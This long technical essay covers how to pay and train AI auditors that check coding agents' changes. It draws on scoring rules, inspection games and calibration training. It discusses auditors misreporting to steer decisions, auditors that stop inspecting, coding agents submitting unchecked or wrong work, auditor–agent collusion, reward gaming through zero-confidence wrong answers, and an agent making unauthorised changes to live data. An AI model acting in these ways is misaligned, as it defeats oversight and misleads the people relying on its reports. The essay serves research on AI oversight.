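A flat fee of 0.84 for each withdrawn change removes the incentive to misreport. An auditor with a belief of exactly 0.20 expects to earn the same amount from an honest report on a released change. An auditor with a lower belief expects to earn more than the fee by reporting honestly, while one with a higher belief expects to earn less than the fee from any report that gets the change released. But the auditor earns 0.84 whether it reports 0.21 or 0.99, so the firm can't use those reports to decide which withdrawn changes to repair first.

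### How the decision rule breaks properness

The flat fee works because the firm has only one risky option and knows its break-even point. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied the more general problem of choosing among several actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts their example, which could describe a choice between two repairs. Repair A works with probability 0.5 and repair B with probability 0.25. The firm picks the one the expert rates higher and pays the log score on that forecast. An honest expert expects a score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the expert instead rates A at 0.2, the firm picks B and the expert expects −0.56, because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the firm always takes the action with the best forecast, no score that treats all outcomes alike removes this problem.

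Paying experts for improving on an earlier forecast creates a different incentive to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the report didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

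Chen and colleagues prove that if a market makes honest forecasts strictly best, it must give every action some chance of being taken. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action the company never takes. Any given report would earn either expert the same expected payment, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both. The remedy is to give every action some chance and divide the score by the probability of the action taken, as with random spot checks. With a single expert, the decision rule can rule out some actions, but only in response to a few exceptional forecasts.

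The company can take its preferred action with a probability as close to 1 as it likes, but the payments for rare actions grow in proportion to their rarity. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that the company's worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability of some action approaches zero.

### Running 2% of flagged changes anyway

In the running example, the firm could release a random 2% of the flagged changes. The careful auditor flags 200 changes a month, of which 80 are faulty, so the firm would release about four and lose about 4 units a month. It can avoid this loss by running the four changes as they are in an isolated copy of its systems instead.

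The firm multiplies the score for each isolated run by 50 and pays the ordinary score for released changes. An auditor with q = 0.9 then expects

0.02 × 50 × 0.91 = 0.91

from an honest report, compared with 0.41 from a report of 0.19 that gets the change released. Honesty is again the best choice. But the honest auditor receives 49.5 if the isolated run shows a fault, 9.5 if it doesn't, and nothing for the other 98% of flagged changes.

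These irregular payments make a month's record hard to interpret. The flagged changes alone give the careful auditor's average score a standard deviation of 0.076, more than three times that auditor's advantage over one that always reports 0.10. As with random spot checks, a fixed part can be added to the pay. Setting it at 0.76 per flagged change lowers the standard deviation to 0.010.

The isolated run also has to reveal the same faults as deployment. Suppose it reveals only 70% of them. If an auditor with q = 0.10 reports honestly, the firm releases the change and the auditor expects 0.910. If it reports 0.20, the firm withdraws the change and an isolated run would show a fault only 7% of the time, so the auditor expects 0.918. An auditor that reads nothing would therefore flag every change.

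A single replay can be unreliable too. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tests when to intervene with language-model agents that use tools. Logs record only what an agent did, so the researchers copied the simulated environment at each checkpoint, forced each permitted intervention and scored what followed. They repeated the whole process three times. The best-scoring intervention changed between repeats at 345 of 725 checkpoints, even though they ran the model at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. A firm that replays an agent's work should therefore do so several times before deciding what the outcome would have been.

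### Giving the auditor a share in the result

A firm that doesn't want to randomise can ask the auditor for a recommendation and pay it according to how well the recommendation works out. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every rule that makes honest recommendations optimal amounts to giving or selling the auditor a share in the firm's project. With a 5% share, the auditor gains 0.05 if a released change is sound and loses 0.20 if it is faulty. At q = 0.9, the auditor expects to lose 0.175 if the firm releases the change, so it recommends withdrawal.

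If the firm offers shares at a range of prices, it can infer from the number the auditor buys how much the auditor expects the recommended action to be worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a principal can't strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome forecast without distorting the recommendation. A withdrawn change is worth 0 to the firm whether q is 0.3 or 0.9, so the firm can't infer q from the shares bought. With several experts, the firm must also prevent them from betting against the project, or some would profit from giving bad advice.

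The principal has to put a value on every outcome. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the probabilities can be useful for other purposes.

Suppose one auditor decides which changes to release and a second only gives advice. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) asks whether an observer can eventually tell which is better informed when both care only about winning the comparison. For accept-or-reject decisions, a suitable scoring test exists if the two choose simultaneously or the adviser goes first, but not if the adviser gives advice after seeing the decision. The firm should therefore collect the advice before the first auditor decides. Even then, the comparison encourages bad decisions. Babichenko proves that with two actions, a scoring test that always identifies the better-informed auditor cannot guarantee more than half the value of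 the best decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half.

### Reports that change the event

A report can also change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose a change has a 0.4 chance of containing a fault, and engineers search harder after a high report, so that they find and repair the fault with probability r. The chance that a fault remains is

f(r) = 0.4 × (1 − r).

The only report that proves correct is about 0.286, because f(0.286) = 0.286. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a report a *fixed point* and use it as their standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

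The Brier score doesn't favour the fixed point. Its expected value is

1 − f(1 − f) − (r − f)²,

and the term f(1 − f) now depends on the report. The auditor does best by reporting 0.333, which lowers the chance of a fault to 0.267. It loses a little accuracy but makes the outcome more predictable, raising its expected score from 0.796 to 0.800.

In this case the distortion leads to more repairs, but the score can also reward harmful influence. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the prediction. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once readers had reacted. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 each score 0.91, while 0.6 scores 0.76. The score therefore favours a near-certain outcome over an uncertain one, but gives the AI no reason to prefer a safe bank to a bank run.

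Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under broad conditions the best-paid report is almost never a fixed point. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error, meaning the gap between the report and the resulting probability, is at most half the steepness of f. Here the steepness is 0.4, so the error is at most 0.2. Other scores can make the error as small as the principal wants for yes-or-no events, but accuracy then matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

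Training on past outcomes avoids rewarding a report for influencing the outcome. If each update improves the report while taking the observed outcomes as given, the reports can settle at a fixed point without training favouring one that makes the outcome predictable. Hudson warns that a model might still learn to choose reports by their expected score, or that developers might select models whose reports made outcomes easier to predict.

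Sometimes no report can be correct, because acting on it changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 1/2. In its simplified example, the outbreak occurs exactly when there is no distancing, so every forecast is wrong. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing can both be correct, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision.

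For the software firm, the equivalent question is "How likely is a fault if we release this change as it is?" This has a correct answer even if a warning leads the firm to withdraw the change. But Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores can still reward false answers, because the answers determine which action the principal takes, and the principal can score only the forecast for that action.

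One of their remedies estimates the squared gap between the report and the resulting probability, without the term that rewards predictability. For example, if two similar changes received the same report r and have independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, the firm can charge the auditor (r − y₁)(r − y₂). If both changes have fault probability f, the expected charge is (r − f)², which is zero at a fixed point. In the repair example, the auditor would then do best to report 0.286.

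### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the firm towards a predictable action, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. If one forecaster lies about the chosen action, another can profit by being honest.

Suppose there are at least two forecasters and the firm judges each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the firm takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every forecast for that action is honest. He also proves that only zero-sum scores can give this guarantee if the rule treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike.

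The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one auditor has found a likely fault and believes q = 0.9, while the other has missed it and reports 0.10. The firm averages their reports and withdraws the change if the average is at least 0.20. If the informed auditor honestly reports 0.9, the firm withdraws the change and both auditors earn 0. If it reports 0.29, the average is 0.195 and the firm releases the change. It then expects to score 0.54 and its rival to score 0.27, so it profits by 0.27 from concealing most of its suspicion.

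Judging each change by the most favourable report doesn't help here, because the firm would follow the uninformed auditor and release the change. Even when all forecasters know the truth, Hudson's main rules give them only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the firm doesn't take. He can strengthen that incentive by having the firm take an action on which forecasters disagree, but then small random errors in the forecasts can determine which action the firm takes.

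Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on the ordinary score learned to influence the decision, and their forecasts across all actions became less accurate. Networks trained on the zero-sum score didn't, and switching already manipulative networks to that score reduced their manipulation. These networks were much simpler than language models, and Hudson lists more complex environments as the next step.

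### What the practical answers measure and cost

| What the firm does | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a random share of flagged changes in isolation | Whether the original change fails in isolation | Noisy pay, and faults that appear only in real use |
| Asks for the probability of a fault if released unchanged | Nothing until the firm tests the original change | Little, but it still needs an outcome to score |
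| Delays the decision until tests finish | Whether the original change fails the tests | Slower releases, and faults the tests miss |
| Hides some reports and scores only those | What happens when nobody sees the report | Ignoring warnings, unless it runs the changes in isolation |
| Scores reports against its own judgment | Agreement with the firm's reviewer | Rewards for predicting the reviewer's mistakes |

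*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes hiding reports from AI systems that only answer questions. Occasionally, an automatic system scores an answer that no person sees. The AI earns a reward only on those occasions, so the answer can't influence the outcome used to score it. If the firm hid 2% of all reports, it would score about 20 changes a month, of which about two would be faulty and only about four would carry a warning. Running 2% of flagged changes in isolation would test the same number of warnings with just four runs, but reports would still influence the changes the firm releases.

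*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using the principal's own information in place of the outcome. The firm could have an engineer examine each withdrawn change and score the auditor against the engineer's verdict. This requires no random releases, but it assumes the firm reports the verdict honestly and the verdict is informative enough about the real outcome.

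If reliable tests take only a few hours, the firm's simplest option is to delay its decision until they finish. It then observes an outcome for every change it tests and doesn't need to multiply any scores. For an urgent security repair, though, even a short delay may be worse than the risk of a fault. In that case, the firm can act on the report at once and test a saved copy of the original change later, provided it asked for the probability of a fault in that version.

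## How the audited agent responds to the auditor's rewards

If the firm trains the coding agent as well as the auditor, the fault rate may not stay at 10%. The coding agent may learn to submit plausible changes it hasn't properly worked out, as long as the auditor rarely checks them closely. The auditor has little reason to check closely if it rarely finds faults. Economists call this an *inspection game*. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and trains a pair of models with rewards that change as the models learn.

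### Why neither agent settles on one action

In the simplest version, the coding agent either does the work properly or misbehaves. At the same time, the auditor decides whether to look. Looking here means sending the change for a full review, which always reveals the truth. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

- The coding agent earns 1 for a change unless a review finds it faulty, in which case it earns 0. Misbehaving is worth an extra 0.3 to it. For instance, earlier training may have rewarded persuasive answers whether or not they were right.
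- The auditor earns 1 for catching misbehaviour. Each look costs it 0.2, and if the change was sound it also pays a false-alarm penalty of 0.5. If it doesn't look, it earns 0.

Each cell of the table gives the coding agent's payoff and then the auditor's.

| | Auditor looks | Auditor doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent behaves | 1 and −0.7 | 1 and 0 |
| Coding agent misbehaves | 0.3 and 0.8 | 1.3 and 0 |

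In every cell, one of the agents would gain by switching actions. If the coding agent behaves, the auditor gains 0.7 by not looking. If the auditor doesn't look, the coding agent gains 0.3 by misbehaving. The auditor then gains 0.8 by looking, and once it looks, the coding agent gains 0.7 by behaving. The game therefore has no *pure equilibrium*, in which each agent always takes the same action.

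This holds as long as the auditor earns more for catching misbehavior than a review costs it, and the coding agent gains less from misbehaving than it loses when caught. If the coding agent gained more than it lost, it would misbehave even under constant review.

### The mixed equilibrium

The game does have an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. An agent randomises only if both of its actions pay the same, so each agent's probabilities have to make the other indifferent. If the coding agent behaves with probability p, an auditor that looks expects

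(1 − p) × catch reward − p × false-alarm penalty − audit cost.

This equals zero, the payoff from not looking, when

p = (catch reward − audit cost)/(catch reward + false-alarm penalty) = 0.8/1.5 = 0.53.

Now let *gap* stand for the difference between what the coding agent earns for an accepted change and for a caught one. If the auditor looks with probability a, misbehaving gains the coding agent 0.3 and costs it a × gap on average. These are equal when

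a = (gain from misbehaving)/gap = 0.3/1 = 0.30.

The coding agent's own payoffs don't appear in the formula for how often it behaves. If the firm doubles the gap to 2 by setting the agent's payoff for a caught change to −1, the auditor reviews 15% of changes instead of 30%, and the coding agent still behaves 53% of the time. The harsher penalty means fewer reviews, but more misbehaviour goes unreviewed. The last column of the table shows unreviewed misbehaviour as a share of all changes.

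| Change to the payoffs | Coding agent behaves | Auditor looks | Unreviewed misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| Gap doubled to 2 | 53% | 15% | 40% |
| Catch reward doubled to 2 | 72% | 30% | 20% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.1 | 60% | 30% | 28% |
| False-alarm penalty removed | 80% | 30% | 14% |

Agarwal and colleagues don't present these formulas as new. Political scientists have called the effect of the larger gap the "paradox of penalties" since George Tsebelis's work in 1989 and 1990. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people inspected less when punishments were harsher, as the theory predicts. But offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts, so a firm shouldn't conclude that penalties never improve behaviour.

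If an auditor is paid by the Brier score at a scale of 11c, a perfect inspection that costs c is worth doing only if at least 10% of changes are faulty. Below that rate the auditor stops reading the changes, so a coding agent whose faults are all deliberate would tend towards a 10% fault rate. Raising the scale to 101c would bring the rate down to 1%.

Review errors weaken deterrence. Suppose that one change in ten turns out the opposite of what the coding agent intended, and that the auditor flags 80% of the faulty changes it reviews and 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 73% of the changes it reviews from a misbehaving agent and 17% from a well-behaved one. Misbehaving raises the chance that a reviewed change is flagged by only 56 percentage points, so the auditor has to review 54% of changes (0.3/0.56) instead of 30%.

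Honest mistakes can also give the auditor a reason to look. If a catch earns more than about 3.6, the auditor does better by looking even when the coding agent always behaves, because 17% of looks still end in a "faulty" verdict. The auditor then always looks and the coding agent always behaves, which is a pure equilibrium. But the firm has to pay for a full review of every change, and more than half of the auditor's rewarded "catches" are sound changes that the review wrongly called faulty.

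Rahman's planted violations similarly keep an auditor looking, provided that the reward for a catch is high enough. With error-free reviews and the original payoffs, the auditor looks only if at least 47% of the changes are faulty. If the only faults are ones the firm plants in 10% of changes, it has to raise the reward for a catch from 1 to 6.5 to make looking worthwhile.

*Alignment as equilibrium design*, an essay by a member of the same team, acknowledges that all of this assumes the two agents don't collude. In the mixed equilibrium, the coding agent's reward averages 1 and the auditor's averages 0. If they could bind themselves to a deal in which the auditor never looks and the coding agent always misbehaves, their combined reward would rise by 0.3 per change, which they could share. If the deal weren't binding, the auditor could gain 0.8 by looking anyway, which is more than the coding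 agent could offer it.

### Committing to a rate of inspection

Penalties lose their effect in the mixed equilibrium because the auditor reviews less often when they rise. If the firm commits to a review rate itself, higher penalties do deter the coding agent. Reviewing slightly more than 30% of changes is enough to make it behave with a gap of 1, and slightly more than 10% is enough with a gap of 3. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) has a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of inspections over several periods. If the inspector can commit to its equilibrium mixture, the inspected party acts legally as long as any inspections remain.

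Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that makes such a commitment. A judge examines every change the auditor flags and a random share of the others, drawn after the change and the auditor's decision whether to flag it are final. If the judge is accurate and the random share is 10%, a gap above 3 deters misbehaviour even if the auditor never flags anything. If the auditor flags 80% of faulty changes, the judge sees 82% of them, and a gap of 0.37 is enough. The protocol can also penalise the auditor for a fault that the random review exposes, so the auditor can't protect itself by staying silent.

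An auditor that commits to an inspection rate may have no reason to deter misbehaviour. Suppose an auditor with the original payoffs chooses its rate first and the coding agent can see it. If the auditor inspects just under 30% of changes, the coding agent misbehaves every time and the auditor gains about 0.24 per change. Inspecting just over 30% would stop the misbehaviour, but the auditor would lose 0.21 per change, so it chooses the lower rate. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, by contrast, a detected violation leaves the inspector worse off than legal behaviour would, so the inspector has a reason to prevent violations.

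Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2004 result by Luciano Andreozzi that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations when the inspector moves first. For example, suppose the coding agent's gain from misbehaving varies evenly between 0 and 1 from change to change, and the gap is 1. The auditor loses 0.2 for every look and 0.8 for every faulty change, caught or not. If its reward per catch is 0.6 or less, it does best to look at every change, and the coding agent never misbehaves. If the reward is 1, the auditor looks at 80% of changes and the coding agent misbehaves on 20%. If the reward is 2, the auditor looks at only 65% and the coding agent misbehaves on 35%, because the auditor gains from having more misbehaviour to catch.

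When the two agents choose at the same time, a larger catch reward has the opposite effect, raising good behaviour from 53% to 72% in the table. This is because the auditor then treats the coding agent's behaviour as given and can't encourage violations by looking less often. The result also depends on how much the auditor itself loses from faults. If it lost nothing, doubling the catch reward from 1 to 2 would make it look 45% of the time instead of 40%, even when it moves first.

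### When companies can see how hard the auditor works

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, study a market in which AI companies observe how much their auditor has invested before they decide how safely to develop their systems. In the simulations, 50 auditors and 50 companies gradually imitate their more successful peers. A high-quality auditor earns 1 less than a low-quality one before any subsidy, and detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time. A low-quality auditor never detects it. The government can't tell the two apart, so it has to choose between paying for results in one of two ways:

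- a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches;
- a fee for every company audited, which the government takes back if it later learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

The bounty fails however large it is, because companies learn to develop safely under a high-quality auditor and unsafely under a low-quality one. The high-quality auditor then has no unsafe development to catch and loses 1, while the low-quality auditor misses the unsafe development and loses nothing, so auditors stop investing in quality. Paying only for catches therefore leads to low-quality auditors, just as paying only for "pass" reports does.

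A high-quality auditor keeps the fee because its companies are safe, and a low-quality auditor forfeits it. When companies adapt in this way, any fee above 1 makes the investment worthwhile. At a fee of 1.2, many but not all of the simulated auditors invested. If companies have become safe regardless of who audits them, a low-quality auditor also keeps the fee and avoids the cost of investing. If companies are unsafe regardless, a high-quality auditor keeps the fee only when it catches both companies in a competing pair. This happens 36% of the time, so it loses 0.57 on average.

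Bova et al. also find that too high a fee slows companies down when the risk is low enough for society to prefer speed. The fee also requires a government that can discover missed violations on its own. Auditors in their model never make false accusations, so a software firm would have to add a penalty for false alarms. Otherwise an auditor could always keep its fee by flagging every change, because it would never miss a fault.

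A principal can create a bounty without meaning to. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system that rates auditors by the violations they find acts as a bounty if ratings bring in future work. A firm would create the same incentive by keeping whichever version of its auditor caught the most faults.

### Rewards that change during training

Agarwal and colleagues point out that two models in training may never reach the mixed equilibrium, because it doesn't generally attract agents that learn gradually. As the coding model improves, its auditor checks its work less often, which makes careless work worthwhile again. They suggest taking advantage of this slow learning with a program that keeps adjusting the rewards. It might hold the pair near the state a principal likes best, in which the coding model behaves and the auditor rarely needs to check. They don't prove that this process converges.

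An experiment tested the idea on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. The audited agent writes a program or declines the task. The auditor reads the program and either writes a single test meant to expose a bug or stays silent. Tests that neither model sees determine whether the program is right. "Misbehaviour" here means submitting a wrong program instead of declining, whether or not it is deliberate.

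The researchers first assigned a value to each outcome: 1 for a correct program without a false alarm, 0.5 for a wrong one that the auditor catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that gets through. They also wrote eight reward tables, which differ in how much they pay for declining, for catches and for other outcomes. Training then ran for 80 rounds:

1. A controller chooses one of the eight tables.
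2. The coding model trains for 75 steps under that table, and then the auditor does.
3. The pair attempts tasks held back from training, and the controller calculates the average value of the outcomes.
4. The controller updates its estimate for that table, giving less weight to older rounds because the models have changed since.

The controller draws a random score around each table's estimated value, with a wider spread for tables it has tried less, and chooses the table with the highest score. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, favours tables that have worked well while still exploring others.

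The comparison runs used fixed rewards. One kept the default reward table throughout, another gave a reward of either 0 or 1 for each outcome, and a third trained the coding model alone for the same total number of steps. The results table shows wrong attempts as a share of all samples, with eight samples for each of 200 held-out tasks.

| Training | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
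| Adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.598 |
| Fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 0.608 |
| Coding model alone | 0.622 |

The adaptive run's rate is 52% below that of the best fixed run. Each row after the first comes from a single training run, so the paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for random variation between training runs. *Alignment as equilibrium design* reports a reduction of about 32% for what appears to be the same comparison. Both are reasons to treat the size of the effect as provisional.

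### Where the improvement came from

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor almost entirely stopped auditing. In a check after round 46, it stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an inspection game, in which the auditor has less incentive to audit as correct programs become common. But wrong attempts still made up about 60% of held-out samples at the end, so at least on those tasks the auditor had many wrong programs left to catch. The reward table may be another cause, because the auditor received no penalty for staying silent about a wrong program but a penalty of 2 for an unusable test, twice its reward for a catch.

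The coding model's behavior fits the theory better than the auditor's does. Under the default table, a wrong program that got through earned 0.1, the same as declining, and a correct one earned 1. Once the auditor was silent, guessing could not earn the coding model less than declining.

Most of the adaptive run's improvement came from declining tasks. When the researchers blocked the final model from declining, it failed on 58% of the validation tasks overall and on 86% of those it would have declined, so it had learned to recognise many of the tasks it couldn't do. The auditor's training contributed less. Pairing the final coding model with the untrained auditor raised the average value from −0.053 to 0.176, and replacing the untrained auditor with the final one raised it only to 0.213.

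It is also unclear how much the adaptation mattered. The controller used every table between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values lay between 0.260 and 0.278, so no table ever clearly stood out as the best. Averaged over the run, the tables rewarded the coding model about 0.17 for declining and about 0.02 for a wrong program that got through, whereas the default table gave 0.1 for both. The mixture of tables therefore gave the model a reason to decline that the default did not. Training with rewards fixed at those averages, or with tables chosen at random, would help show whether the controller's choices made a difference.

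A fixed reward for declining can easily make a model decline too often. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the coding model alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the time. Declining should have had the higher expected reward only on tasks the model expected to solve less than one time in ten.

The adaptively trained model made wrong attempts on 56.75% of 400 programming-contest tasks from LiveCodeBench, a different benchmark, compared with 84% for the model trained on fixed 0-or-1 rewards. But the overall value of its outcomes was lower than that of the fixed-reward model, the coding model trained alone, and the original model. Agarwal and colleagues say this is because it declined much more often on these tasks, which were harder than the ones it had trained on.

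The model failed 99% of the declined tasks when forced to attempt them, so lost correct answers can explain little of the shortfall. A more likely explanation is that the researchers valued a wrong program that the auditor catches at 0.5 and a declined task at only 0.1. If the auditor catches more than 73% of wrong programs, submitting one is worth more on average than declining. A firm that wants its coding agent to admit when it can't do a task should value declining above submitting a wrong program that gets caught.

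## Whether language-model auditors learn to report honestly

Training may not lead a model to report honestly, even when honest reporting provably earns the most. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps and can reinforce only the reports the model produces. To measure what training adds, a firm first needs to know how well models judge when nothing depends on their reports.

### Judgment without incentives

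Apollo Research had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding records and compared their ratings with reference ratings from a longer process that used several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, put the records in much the same order as the reference (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order). Models differed more over the ratings themselves. In one record, an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a whole production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference rating was 8 out of 10. GPT-5.5 gave 7, Opus 4.8 gave 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2, even though Sonnet 4.6 had noticed the violation. Of these three ratings, only GPT-5.5's would have led to a review at a firm that reviewed everything rated 7 or higher.

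Apollo Research calls this calibration, but a severity rating isn't a probability. Its figures measure how close a model's ratings came to reference ratings, which language models produced. Apollo Research adjusted the process for producing the reference ratings until they matched its own judgment in 99 of 100 cases.

Models from the same developer tended to make the same errors. The differences between their ratings and the reference correlated at up to 0.78 for pairs of Claude models and at 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging ratings from different developers' models therefore improved the ratings more than asking one model several times.

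*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* measures calibration in the usual sense, because it asks models for the probability that their answers are right. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, all eight models were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

In the same study, eight models judged one another's answers to text questions, which is closer to an auditor's job. Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers. But about 81% of those answers were correct, so accepting every one would have been almost as accurate. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones.

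A firm could use such a judge to estimate another model's accuracy, but it would first need human-checked answers to measure the judge's error rates. On the text questions, this method would have required fewer human checks than checking a random sample of answers for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models. With Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, it would have required four times as many. On MMMU-Pro, it would not have reduced the number of human checks for any pair. Nobody paid these models to misreport, so better incentives alone may not correct their errors.

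### How a proper score becomes a training reward

The firm can train its auditor on the Brier score by having it review an already tested change several times, scoring each report, and reinforcing the higher-scoring attempts. All the attempts share one outcome, so the lowest reported probability of a fault always scores best on a sound change, and the highest always scores best on a faulty one. Honest reporting scores best only on average over many changes.

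Suppose 30% of changes of a certain kind are faulty, and the auditor reports either 0.25 or 0.35 on each attempt. The lower report scores 0.06 higher on a sound change, and the higher report scores 0.14 higher on a faulty one. Since 0.7 × 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.14 both equal 0.042, the two effects cancel and the reports stay around 0.30.

Some common training algorithms upset this balance by rescaling the scores for each change so that they always have the same spread. The differences of 0.06 and 0.14 then count equally, and because sound changes are more common, the auditor's reports drift towards 0. The auditor becomes overconfident even though the firm used a strictly proper score and accurate tests. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave out this rescaling in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

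A firm that already has the outcomes may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that training a model directly on the proper score reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling attempts. Reinforcement learning is better when the firm sees only the result of the action the model chose. It is also useful when the auditor writes out its reasoning before reporting, because it can improve both the reasoning and the final number.

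### Rewarding the answer along with the confidence

Many models have to give an answer and say how confident they are in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do both. If r is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (r − y)².

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports r = p, the expected reward is

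p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that other proper scores also work if they are bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

Without the first term, the model could earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on the Brier score alone or the log score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

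Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily causes a milder version of this problem. With weight k, an honest attempt that has probability p of being correct receives an average reward of (1 − k)p + kp², while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence receives 0. If k = 2, the wrong answer receives the higher reward whenever p is below 1/2. On questions from which the researchers had sometimes removed evidence, a model trained with k = 2 answered 53% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. With k = 1, accuracy was close to 63% and 21%.

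Training with k = 2 reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another. A model may fail to find an exploit that the reward favours, so a successful training run doesn't prove that the reward is safe.

An auditor that reports the probability of a fault in someone else's code can't fix the outcome it is predicting, because it doesn't choose whether the code is faulty. But an auditor that has to point to the faulty line could name a blank line and accurately report a confidence of 0. If the firm scores the confidence, it should also reward the auditor for finding the right line.

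### What this training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other benchmarks. The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error (ECE), computed with ten groups of reports.

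| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other benchmarks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correct answers and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

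The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar tasks, the combined reward produced less than half the calibration error of rewarding correct answers alone, but confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A firm that trains its auditor on one codebase should therefore recheck the auditor's calibration before using it on another.

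Most of the gain came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. The model rewarded only for correct answers had an error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was prompted to do this analysis. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, combines the same two rewards and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

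A model can have low calibration error without having learned to recognise its mistakes. The model's Brier penalty was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 if it had always reported its overall accuracy of 0.62. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it was more confident in the correct one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. An auditor that performed this way would give reports that match the fault rate on average but separate faulty changes from sound ones only moderately well.

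Tan and colleagues found that the choice of strictly proper score also affects what a model learns. One of their scores comes from a curve that bends about 500 times as sharply near 0 as at 0.5, so it penalises overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. Models trained on it were almost as overconfident as those rewarded only for correct answers. The Brier score, which penalises both errors equally, produced well-calibrated models on the same dataset. Honest reports are optimal under both scores, so the two sets of models would have been equally well calibrated if training had reached the optimum in both cases.

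### A debate in which neither side learned

Damani and colleagues used questions that came with an answer key. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained an auditor-like model on the Brier score in a harder setting, where another model chose what it had to judge. They used *prover–estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 as a way to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a step that is too hard to check.

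1. The prover claims that a certain answer to a question about a long passage is correct, and splits the claim into simpler ones.
2. The estimator states the probability that each of these subclaims is true.
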